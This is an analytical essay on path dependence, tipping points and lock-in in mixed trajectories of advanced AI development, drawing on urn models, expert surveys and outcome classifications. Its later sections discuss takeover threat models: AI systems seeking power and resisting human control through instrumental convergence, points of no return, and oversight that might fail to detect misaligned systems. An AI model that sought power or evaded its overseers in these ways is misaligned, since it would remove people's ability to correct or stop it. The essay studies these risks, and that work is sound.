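# Path dependence and tipping points in mixed trajectories of advanced AI development

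## What path dependence, tipping points and lock-in mean

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often focus on two outcomes. In one, people build very capable AI systems without solving alignment, the problem of making such systems pursue the goals their builders intend. The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In the other, people solve alignment and get a future close to the best one possible. Plotted as a probability distribution over the value of the future, these forecasts have one peak near zero, another near the maximum, and very little in between.

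An undated essay, *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value*, sketches that two-peaked curve but rejects it as a forecast. Its author expects AI to improve gradually, so that weaker systems will have changed the world, and on balance made it more resilient, before any system could permanently disempower humanity. The author also thinks that a system can be a superhuman mathematician without being superhuman at much else, and that people will find AI systems easier to trade with than many suppose. Alignment may be fairly easy, in the author's view, but humanity may never use it to pursue a grand moral ideal. The author therefore expects a future of compromise among many parties, rather like the present. The essay offers little argument for these quick judgements, but they are a fair first description of a mixed trajectory.

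A trajectory is the course of AI development and its effects over time, not just the state it ends in. A mixed trajectory leads to a mixed outcome, which is a lasting state that is neither an existential catastrophe nor a near-best future, or that is good in some respects and bad in others. An example would be a world where most diseases are cured but a small group has permanent control. The two-peaked curve covers only end states. To tell whether a middle outcome could last or the world would slide towards one of the peaks, we need an account of how earlier events shape later ones. The main concepts for this are path dependence, tipping points and lock-in, and a small model makes each precise.

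### Path dependence

A process is path-dependent when its long-run result depends on the order or timing of earlier events, and not only on starting conditions and lasting causes. The usual illustration, which goes back to the mathematician George Pólya, is an urn that holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red and one blue, so the chance of drawing red rises from one half to two thirds. This is positive feedback, in which a change amplifies itself. Negative feedback counteracts a change. Neither term implies that the effect is good or bad.

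The urn's share of red can settle anywhere from 0 to 100%, and every share is equally likely. Four draws show why. The chance of three reds followed by a blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is 1/20. The chance of a blue followed by three reds is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Three reds and a blue can come in four orders, each with a chance of 1/20, so the total chance is 1/5. The same arithmetic gives a chance of 1/5 each for zero, one, two and four reds. The pattern holds for any number of draws, so the distribution of the final share is flat.

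The share does settle, though, and fairly soon. Before the first draw, the standard deviation of the final share is 29 percentage points. If the urn is evenly split after 10 draws, the standard deviation of the remaining change is 14 points. For an even split after 100 draws it is 5 points, and after 1,000 it is 1.6. A large late swing is still possible, but it becomes less likely because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. For the same reason, an early intervention has a much larger effect than a late one. Adding ten extra red balls at the start raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 92%, while adding them to an evenly split urn after 1,000 draws raises it to only 50.5%.

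If the feedback is stronger, so that the chance of drawing a colour rises with the square of its share, the chance of red at two red and one blue is 4/5 instead of 2/3. One more red raises it to 9/10, and another to 16/17. This urn tips, meaning that one colour always takes over, whereas the first urn settles on a mixture. In about 54% of runs, every later draw matches the colour of the first ball drawn. Starting from 53 red balls and 47 blue, red takes over about 85% of the time, and from 60 and 40, more than 99% of the time.

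Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, work out the general rule. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour with k balls is proportional to k^β. If β is below 1, two evenly matched colours end up with half each, whatever happened early on. If β is exactly 1, the result is a random lasting mixture. If β is above 1, one colour wins all but finitely many draws. To see why the boundary is at 1, imagine that each colour has its own clock and waits an average of 1/k^β units of time for its next ball when it has k balls. With β = 2, the expected waits are 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. A colour therefore gains infinitely many balls in a finite time, and the first to do so leaves the other with a finite number. With β = 1, the expected waits are 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. That sum grows without limit, so neither colour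 gains infinitely many balls in a finite time, and both keep growing.

The three regimes produce three shapes of forecast: a single peak in the middle, a flat line, and two peaks at the extremes. Someone who draws two peaks for AI because its effects feed on themselves is in effect claiming strong feedback, like that of the squared urn. But if alignment is simply easy or simply hard, and nobody yet knows which, a careful forecaster will also draw two peaks, even though no early event makes any difference. A reader therefore can't tell from the curve alone whether the outcome is still open or is already settled but unknown.

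The economist W. Brian Arthur applied this reasoning to technology. His *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) considers buyers who arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. In his earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), half the buyers naturally prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each buyer values the natural advantage of their preferred technology at 10 units, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds one unit to its value. While neither technology leads by more than 10 adopters, buyers follow their own taste, and the lead changes at random. These random changes eventually give one technology a lead of more than 10, and every later buyer then chooses it, including those who naturally prefer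 the other. If adoption instead made each technology less attractive, a large lead would send buyers to the other one, and the two would share the market.

A run of "small events" decides which technology wins. Arthur uses the term for events too small for the observer's model to include, so even an observer who knows all the costs and tastes cannot predict the winner. For example, on an island where cars have just arrived and there is no rule of the road, a dog running into the street might settle which side everyone drives on. The winner is not necessarily the better technology, and a small subsidy will not dislodge it because its lead keeps growing.

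In *Path Dependence*, the social scientist Scott Page (2006) complained that the term had become a fashionable way to say that history matters, and he separated several claims that people conflate. The most useful distinction is between history that affects the next outcome and history that affects the long run. If each draw from the urn instead adds a ball of the opposite colour, every draw depends on earlier ones, but the share of each colour always returns to one half. Evidence that one event affected the next therefore doesn't show that it affected the long-run outcome.

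Page also pointed out that the order of draws doesn't matter in Pólya's urn. Drawing three reds and a blue leaves the same urn in any order. He called such processes "phat-dependent", using an anagram of "path", and kept "path-dependent" for those in which order can matter. In one of his examples of path dependence, the first ball drawn determines the colour of about half of all the balls ever added to the urn, the second about a quarter, and so on. Most writers on AI use the broader sense, which includes Pólya's urn. The narrower sense is relevant to claims that a particular sequence was decisive, for instance that safety rules had to come before deployment.

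Processes also differ in which part of their history affects the outcome. In one of Page's urns, three draws of the same colour in a row remove the other colour for good, so only the early path matters. In another, each added ball disappears after a fixed number of rounds, so only recent events matter. A society could likewise depend heavily on its recent past without being affected by its distant past.

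Increasing returns, where each success makes further success more likely, are neither necessary for long-run dependence nor enough to produce it. They are not enough because when only one option has strong feedback, the result is predictable. Page gives the example of cars a century ago, when petrol, steam and electric models all became cheaper and more convenient as they spread. Petrol was far easier to carry to farms in a mostly rural America, and Page thought it would win almost every time if history were rerun a million times.

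Page's hardest test for claims that history matters comes from a theorem about random processes. If a process has a finite number of states, transition rules that never change, and some route, however unlikely, from every state to every other, then in the long run it visits each state with a fixed frequency that does not depend on where it began. A claim that history matters forever therefore requires showing that the rules change, the set of possible states keeps growing, or some state has no way back. Page added a practical exception, which is that the long run may take so long to arrive that it is useless as a prediction.

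### Tipping points

A tipping point is a point at which a small further change moves a system into a different lasting state through the system's own feedback. Researchers define the term in many ways, and *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) found 23 distinct features in their definitions. "Threshold" is a broader term for a value of some measured quantity at which behaviour changes or a rule applies. For example, a law that covers AI models above a certain amount of computing power sets a threshold, but a model can cross it without moving any system into a different lasting state.

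The simplest model is the equation

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

Here x is the state of the system and h is an outside condition that someone can turn up or down. The left side is the rate at which x changes. The term x is positive feedback, which drives the system away from 0, and −x³ is negative feedback, which keeps it from moving away indefinitely. When h is 0, the system can rest at −1 or +1. It can also balance at 0, but the slightest push sends it away. It moves to −1 from any starting point below 0 and to +1 from any starting point above 0. These two sets of starting points are called basins of attraction, and 0 is the border between them.

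Suppose the system sits at −1 and h rises slowly. At h = 0.2, the lower resting state has moved only to −0.88, but the border has moved from 0 to −0.21. A push of 0.67 can now carry the system across the border, down from 1 at the start. At h of about 0.385, the lower resting state and the border meet at −0.58 and both vanish. The system then jumps to the only remaining resting state, near +1.15.

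Lowering h back to 0.38 does not return the system to the lower state, because the upper state still exists there, as it does at 0 and −0.3. The system drops only when h falls below about −0.385, where the upper state disappears. Hysteresis means that reversing a shift requires pushing its cause back well past the point where the shift occurred. Between the two thresholds, the state depends on which side the system came from as well as on the current value of h, so hysteresis is a kind of path dependence.

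Klose, Karle and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate*, use a general form of this equation to represent ice sheets, ocean currents and lakes that turn from clear to murky. They study what happens when one such system influences another. Suppose the second system's equation has an added term equal to 0.2 times the state of the first. While the first is at −1, the second will not tip until its own h reaches 0.585. If the first flips to +1, that threshold drops to 0.185. A second system resting at h = 0.3 will then tip, even though its own outside condition has not changed. Examining each system separately would show how far each was from its own threshold but miss this danger.

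The tipping described so far happens when a condition moves slowly past a critical value. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) showed that noise and how fast conditions change can each tip a system on their own.

Noise can push a system over the border while the condition stays fixed. At h = 0.2, a run of random shocks that adds up to 0.67 is enough. How long this takes depends heavily on the system. *Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (Ma, Sudakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of magnetism with two stable states, where the typical waiting time grows exponentially with the number of interacting parts. Shocks can carry this model from either state to the other, so it meets the conditions of Page's theorem and its starting point is irrelevant in the very long run. With enough parts, however, that long run may be too far off to matter in practice.

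The speed at which a condition changes is the least intuitive cause of tipping. Sometimes the change moves a system's resting state without removing it, and the system tips if it follows too slowly. Ashwin and colleagues take the equation dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, in which λ rises at a steady rate r. The stable resting state lies at −λ − √μ, so it moves down at speed r. Within that state's basin, the system can move down no faster than μ. If r is smaller than μ, the system follows the resting state at a constant distance. If r is larger, it falls further behind until it crosses the border of the basin and runs away.

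The same paper reports this behaviour in a simple model of the Earth's temperature. The model's parameters moved between the same start and end values each time, and only the pace varied. At a rate of 0.18 per year the temperature wobbled and returned to its resting state, but at 0.19 it ran away. If societies adapt to AI in a similar way, a change they could absorb over thirty years might overwhelm them in three, and there would be no fixed safe level of AI capability. This remains an analogy, because nobody has an equation that describes how a society behaves.

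Speed can also help. Ashwin and colleagues note that a condition may pass through a dangerous range so fast that the system never tips. In the equation with h, when h is 0.4, just over the threshold, x takes about 17 units of time to move from −1 to 0. By comparison, a small disturbance at h = 0 loses most of its size in half a unit. The system returns to the lower state if h is brought back to 0 before x reaches 0, the border at h = 0. If h can only be lowered to 0.3, this has to happen earlier, before x reaches −0.34.

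The point of no return is the last moment at which the relevant actors could still have prevented an outcome. It depends on what those actors can do as well as on the system, and it need not coincide with the tipping point. It can also pass well before the outcome is visible. Some early-warning signals rely on the slow recovery from disturbances that precedes the first kind of tipping, but noise or rapid change can tip a system whose recovery has not slowed.

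### Lock-in

In everyday use, lock-in suggests a state that nobody can leave. The philosopher Toby Ord uses similar wording in *The Precipice*, where key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in differently in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research group Forethought. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.) They consider a feature of the long-run future locked in at a given time if it was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability afterwards.

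Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are referring to the uncertainty of an observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still has to treat things like the weather as random. This solves the problem with the two-peaked curve. If alignment has been hard all along, it is not a lock-in event when researchers find this out, because the well-informed observer's forecast does not change. Human extinction is a lock-in event, and so is the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions, if no one could ever coordinate them again.

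One reason not to define lock-in more simply, as a state with no exit, is that "impossible to change" raises the question of who would make the change. That question has no clear answer when the beings in charge were designed to dislike certain changes, because they could be described as either unable or merely unwilling to choose otherwise. William MacAskill makes a related point in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Rulers who shape society to their liking and keep it that way forever could change their minds at any time, but they never do. MacAskill regards such cases as among the central examples of lock-in, and a definition that requires exit to be impossible would exclude them.

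The no-exit idea also depends on the assumption that something has to stay the same. MacAskill gives a hypothetical example in which either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the arrival of AI far beyond human ability. In both cases, the form of government might keep changing for centuries, and no particular state of affairs would last. The range of possible futures would still depend on which country had won, which is enough to meet the uncertainty definition.

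In the earlier models, lock-in and tipping can each occur without the other. At the start of the plain urn process, the final share of red could be anything, but after 1,000 draws it will almost certainly lie within a few percentage points of the current share. The share has then locked in, even though no colour has won, no tipping point has passed, and no single draw can be identified as the cause. In the equation with h, the system can tip without locking in. If it tips into the upper state while people are still able, and likely, to lower h below −0.385 and bring it back, the well-informed observer would not yet call anything locked in.

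Lock-in is therefore a matter of degree. MacAskill agrees that no clear boundary separates it from other strong path dependence, since nobody has fixed what counts as "notable" uncertainty. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. By coincidence, the first draw from the red and blue urn also cuts the variance of the final share by a third, from 1/12 to 1/18, which lowers the standard deviation from 29 points to 24. That is a large reduction for one draw or one century, but it still leaves most of the range open. MacAskill's figure is a personal judgement and isn't based on a model of this kind.

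As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit, the definition fails to distinguish a society that hastily makes its current opinions permanent from one that has reflected for a very long time, remains willing to listen, and is unlikely to hear anything new. It counts both as locked in, though most people would fear the first and might welcome the second. The definition also doesn't treat lock-in as bad in itself, since it covers a lasting guarantee of basic rights as well as a lasting tyranny.

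## How the outcomes between catastrophe and success are classified

Anyone who expects lock-in also has to say what the future might settle into. Writers have drawn up many lists of possible outcomes, and the same world can count as a catastrophe on one list and be among the best outcomes on another.

### Classes of failure and classes of path

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out four classes of existential catastrophe in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He defined them in terms of technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. In extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good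 prospects but later ruins them permanently.

AI could lead to any of these outcomes. A virus designed with AI might kill everyone. An AI-run surveillance state might suppress research forever, which would be stagnation. Machines without consciousness might replace people and build an advanced civilisation that nobody experiences, which would be a flawed realisation. Or people might flourish for centuries with the help of AI and then destroy their civilisation in a war fought with AI.

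Bostrom was defining what to avoid, so he didn't need to divide up the other outcomes. A barely tolerable future therefore falls in the same unnamed category as a near-best one, and the boundary between that category and existential catastrophe is vague. If a civilisation achieved 30% of the value it could have achieved, two people could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had occurred.

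Stagnation raises a different problem. Humanity could ban any AI more capable than today's, never lift the ban, and live in comfort and freedom for a million years. Many people would call this a success, but if the ban keeps humanity far short of technological maturity, it is an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's scheme, because most of humanity's potential goes unused.

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) classifies the whole paths civilisation could take, including successful ones. On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly recognisable, as it might if AI turned out to be one more useful technology. On a catastrophe trajectory, it suffers severe harm, for example from an AI-assisted attack that destroys industry. On a technological transformation trajectory, technology fundamentally changes its course, as AI that did nearly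 all work might. On an astronomical trajectory, it expands into space, perhaps with AI-run spacecraft going first.

These classes overlap, as the paper acknowledges. The survivors of a catastrophe might die out, live on without farming or industry, or rebuild and eventually settle other planets. The last path belongs to both the catastrophe and astronomical classes, so we can't infer where a path ends from the fact that it includes a catastrophe.

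The status quo class is also hard to define, since it could require the state of the world to persist or only its trends. Some forecasts of radical transformation simply extend the steady improvement of computer hardware, so a continuing trend can lead to an unrecognisable world. Baum and colleagues restrict the class to futures without radical change in either sense, and they doubt that any such future would last, because civilisation is likely to die out or transform eventually. A middling state could still last for centuries first, so whether it counts as lasting depends on the period a forecaster considers.

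Baum and colleagues draw their trajectories as lines on a graph and deliberately leave the vertical axis unlabeled, because people with different ethical views would measure different things. Total welfare, average welfare and the welfare of the worst off can move in different directions on the same trajectory. Baum and colleagues add that if animals count, the value of the present world may already be negative, given the estimated 68 billion animals slaughtered for food in 2012. A future that is excellent for people could then be terrible overall.

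### Routes and end states

More recent work on AI pays closer attention to how bad outcomes come about. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three endpoints, extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, and describe two kinds of route. In an acute catastrophe, an AI-related hazard has serious effects that spread, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers enormous damage, and recovery fails. In gradual disempowerment, people hand consequential decisions to AI, and their influence erodes until they have no realistic way to regain it. This can happen without a disaster, and people might remain alive and prosperous at the end.

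Sienicki and Sienicki require separate evidence for every step on a route. Evidence that people delegate many decisions to AI, for instance, doesn't prove that they can't take those decisions back. This requirement is useful, but none of the three endpoints describes a world that stops partway along either route. Such a world might have lost a tenth of its population, or have kept elections that decide very little.

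Other schemes classify the routes to outcomes almost entirely, rather than the outcomes themselves. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control, along seven dimensions. The dimensions include whether anyone intends the harm, whether AI causes it by succeeding or by failing, whether one system or many are involved, and whether the harm follows a straight causal chain or arises from feedback. These distinctions help in choosing safeguards, since customer checks can stop a deliberate attacker but not an accident. However, none of the seven dimensions covers whether the harm is reversible, which is the difference between a setback and a lasting outcome.

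The undated forum post *Ranking the endgames of AI development* classifies end states, aiming to get beyond the usual two outcomes. It divides the future with eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that convincingly outperforms every human at every cognitive task, and whether AI permanently takes control of the planet's resources. The answers lead to twelve "endgames", which the author ranks by personal preference. A world where society controls ASI and also respects animals and possibly sentient AI ranks first. A world where ASI benefits only humans ranks fourth, because factory farms might survive in it. A tyranny in which AI rules over people who are worse off than today ranks eighth, and everyone's death ranks tenth, above two worlds of extreme suffering.

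The tree's numerical cut-offs make it clearer than most classifications. A disaster counts as a major catastrophe only if humanity has not regained its present technological level a century later. Another question is whether humans would be better off on average than in 2025, but an average does not show how gains and losses are distributed. Suppose incomes rise by 50% for everyone in one world, while in another they rise by 120% for half the population and fall by 20% for the other half. The average gain is the same, so if average income is the measure, both worlds take the same branch.

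One commenter objected that major catastrophe, ninth on the list, is an event rather than a trajectory, since a society might recover or decline further. The author agreed that it was an outlier and described the endgames as states that might dominate the next few centuries or the next millennium. The author also acknowledged that several endgames could exist at once in different places.

The word "mixed" is ambiguous when one list contains both events and end states. It can mean a bad route to a good end, a mediocre end, or an end that is good for some people and bad for others. The table below classifies one AI-related world of each kind under four of the schemes.

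| World | Bostrom | Baum and colleagues | Sienicki and Sienicki | *Ranking the endgames* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-designed virus kills a tenth of humanity, but survivors recover within 30 years and build a near-best future | No existential catastrophe | Catastrophe, then transformation | No endpoint reached | Possibly 1st of 12, since only what follows the recovery counts |
| A permanent ban on more capable AI keeps humanity comfortable but far below its potential | Permanent stagnation | Status quo, while it lasts | No endpoint reached | "No ASI", 3rd of 12 |
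| A few companies control obedient ASI forever, and most other people are poor and powerless | Flawed realisation, if bad enough | Transformation | Disempowerment, unless the owners' influence counts as humanity's | "Aligned to creators", 5th of 12 |

People who agree that the future will be "mixed" may therefore make entirely different forecasts. Someone who expects the virus and the recovery thinks humanity will get nearly everything it could want after a horrific delay, while someone who expects permanent rule by a few companies may foresee no disaster.

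### What experts expect

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about outcomes between the extremes. In a question quoted in its *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, it asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

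The averages from 738 researchers in 2022 appear below beside those from a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a decade earlier. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reposting of their paper, reports answers in the same five categories, but to a question about superintelligence.

| Long-run impact | Müller and Bostrom, all respondents | Müller and Bostrom, most-cited AI authors | AI Impacts, 2022 |
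|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 20% | 24% |
| On balance good | 28% | 40% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 17% | 19% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 13% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 8% | 14% |

In 2022 the three middle categories together received 61% of the probability. Many researchers must have put substantial probability on the middle themselves, because disagreement between people who each expected one extreme or the other would have left it empty. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey also spread their probability across outcomes. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

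The median answer for "extremely bad" in 2022 was 5%, well below the 14% average, because a minority gave very high estimates. AI Impacts found that 9% of respondents put the chance at 50% or more, and their answers account for at least 4.5 of the 14 percentage points.

These categories still leave the meaning of "mixed" open. "On balance good" could describe a small benefit for everyone or a huge benefit for most people at the expense of the rest. "More or less neutral" could mean that little changes, or that enormous gains and losses cancel out. Because the question concerned the long run, a terrible century followed by a wonderful future would count as good.

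AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the group invited researchers who had published at six leading venues, that about 10% replied, and that it analyzed 1,580 responses. Respondents gave a mean probability of 18.3%, and a median of 10%, that AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In 2023, the mean for this question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes in full, was 16.2% and the median was 5%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the newest survey said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more.

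The sample probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues, and the answers predate nearly all the progress of 2025 and 2026. The answers also depend heavily on wording, since respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 but of automating every occupation only by 2098. The extinction question also combines outcomes that Sienicki and Sienicki separate, because both human extinction and a prosperous but powerless humanity count towards the 10%.

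A newer poll measures the share of researchers who chose each answer, not the probability they gave each outcome. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. Each respondent chose one answer, so if all of them gave catastrophe a 10% chance and success a 90% chance, nobody would choose the extremely negative answer.

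Surveys also set very different thresholds for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 under business as usual. Losses of more than $100 billion, under a thousandth of the world's annual output, were enough to count as catastrophic. The experts also rated severity on a five-point scale, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) notes that they assigned probability to the middle of the scale as well as the catastrophic end.

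The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a much higher threshold, counting an event as a catastrophe only if it kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the institute's panel gives a 10% chance that AI will cause such an event by 2100. Humanity could recover from an event of this kind, so this 10% isn't comparable with AI Impacts' 10% either.

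The same panel offers the most concrete picture of a mixed outcome. It compares a slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, with a rapid one, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 under slow progress and 95 under rapid progress. Growth in advanced economies would rise from about 2% a year to 5% in 2050, while developing economies would gain far less. Average life satisfaction worldwide, now 5.44 out of 10, would barely change by 2040. The median expert also gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would turn authoritarian by 2040 under rapid progress. These medians come from separate questions, so they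 don't describe a single future that any panelist expects, and the gains in life expectancy may not occur together with the loss of democracies.

Institutions tend to build their scenarios around the speed of AI progress, which describes the path rather than the outcome. The European think tank CFG, for example, expects national or regional rules and occasional broad international agreements if progress slows. If progress stays fast, CFG thinks governments might regulate strictly, form military partnerships with AI companies, or act so slowly that the companies gain leverage over them. Either speed could lead to a good or bad outcome.

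The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a figure of 23% for the rapid scenario, which is easy to misread as the probability of that scenario. As a correction discussed under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains, experts were predicting what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert who was certain of a borderline world, in which about a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid", could give the same answer.

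### The same risk with different decisions

Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, both put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10%, the newest AI Impacts median. Ada puts 80% on a near-best future and 10% on a mediocre one, while Ben puts 10% on a near-best future and 80% on a mediocre one. If a near-best future scores 100, a mediocre one 40 and a catastrophe 0, the expected score is 84 for Ada and 42 for Ben.

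Suppose Ada and Ben can each fund one of two programmes. A safety programme would halve the risk of catastrophe and leave the other outcomes in the same proportions to one another, which would add 4.7 points to Ada's expected score and 2.3 to Ben's. A programme of political reform would turn a quarter of mediocre futures into near-best ones, which would add 1.5 points for Ada and 12 for Ben. On these numbers, Ada should fund safety and Ben should fund reform, even though they assign the same probability to catastrophe.

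They should also disagree about centralising control. Suppose giving one government a monopoly on advanced AI would halve the risk of catastrophe but turn a fifth of the remaining near-best futures into mediocre ones. Ada's expected score falls from 84 to 78.5, while Ben's rises from 42 to 43.1. Ada, the more optimistic of the two, should oppose the monopoly because she considers near-best futures far more likely than Ben does and so has more to lose.

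Ben's choice depends on the mediocre future's score of 40. If it scored 90 instead, the safety programme would add 4.6 points for Ben and the reform only 2, so he would fund safety as well. The choice of reform also depends on how scores are distributed across lives. If everyone's life in Ben's mediocre future scores 40, reformers should look for whatever is holding the whole society back. If half the lives score 80 and half score 0, they should start with who owns and controls the AI. If many of Ada's near-best futures begin with a disaster that humanity survives, food stockpiles and backup power could save millions of lives without changing her forecast of the end state.

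## The view that one event decides between catastrophe and success

Ada and Ben both assume that a mediocre future could last. Some of the best-known writers on AI risk doubt this. They agree that many conditions lie between catastrophe and safety, and that the world is in one of them now, but they think all of these conditions are unstable. In their view, once AI systems could defeat all opposition, either the systems would share human aims closely enough for people to be safe, or humans would lose control for good. In the tipping-point model, this would place today's world near the border between two basins of attraction, where it can stay only temporarily.

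### Why there would be no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website, they divide AI development into a period "Before", when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone, and a period "After", when a superintelligence or a group of them could do so if they preferred to. Engineers have to align AI in the first period, and the alignment then has to hold in the second, under conditions in which nobody could have tested it thoroughly.

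Engineers usually learn from failure. The first rockets of a new design tend to explode on the launch pad, and the next ones are better. On this view, if alignment fails once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, nobody is left to build the next version. Yudkowsky does not think that alignment is impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He would also settle for a significant chance that anyone survives. But people normally learn what goes into such a textbook by making mistakes and surviving them.

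Many people doubt that an AI system with aims unlike ours would leave us alone. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, explains this doubt using instrumental convergence, an idea from Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek them. They would compete with people for energy and materials and have reason to resist anyone who tried to control them.

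The same paper gives an argument for instability based on human behaviour rather than on AI. Suppose a company builds a highly capable AI system that flies off into space and harms nobody. The company has gained nothing it can sell, so it goes back to building a system it can use. Or suppose that people learn to supervise powerful AI perfectly. Researchers will then feel free to build something more powerful, and may accept slightly less control in return for much more capability. In both cases, a comfortable intermediate state encourages further development, which brings that state to an end. If this is right, development continues until someone, human or machine, is able and willing to stop it everywhere.

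### When it becomes too late

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. This decisive moment need not look like a takeover. He quotes Toby Ord, who advises focusing on when people can still act rather than when the catastrophe happens.

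Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and rival developers will soon release their own systems before anyone can persuade them not to. An AI conquest might take years, but the outcome is already settled. In the second, weaker AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow AI development. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously.

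Economic statistics might give no warning either. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could plausibly come before world output starts to grow noticeably faster, though he says his arguments are not conclusive and that growth could speed up first.

If Kokotajlo is right, the absence of a visible crisis is weak evidence of safety. But his argument makes the view that one event decides the outcome harder to test, because its defenders can always answer a critic who points to years of calm by saying that the moment has already passed. It also makes it less clear that there is a single decisive event. Only the first example involves a system that could overpower humanity. The other two describe politics going wrong over time, and Kokotajlo accepts that people might lose influence gradually over several years, or might have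 begun to lose it already. Even the situation in the first example would no longer be hopeless if governments could agree to stop rival developers within a month.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the case for catastrophe to two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful. The second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false, and the paper describes four main ways this could happen, each with its own difficulty:

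- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough. The difficulty is that AI has improved quickly, with enormous amounts of money and talent behind it.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the dangerous research. But every country and company has reason to continue while the others stop, and the ban would have to last for thousands of years.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI systems have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity. Competition for resources and control makes this harder.
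- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable systems that have such a goal. Human supervisors and off switches sometimes fail, though, and even small risks add up.

The probability of catastrophe is the product of the chances that each of the four ways to avoid it fails. If each has a 10% chance of working, all four fail with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. The table shows the paper's five illustrative forecasters.

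| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

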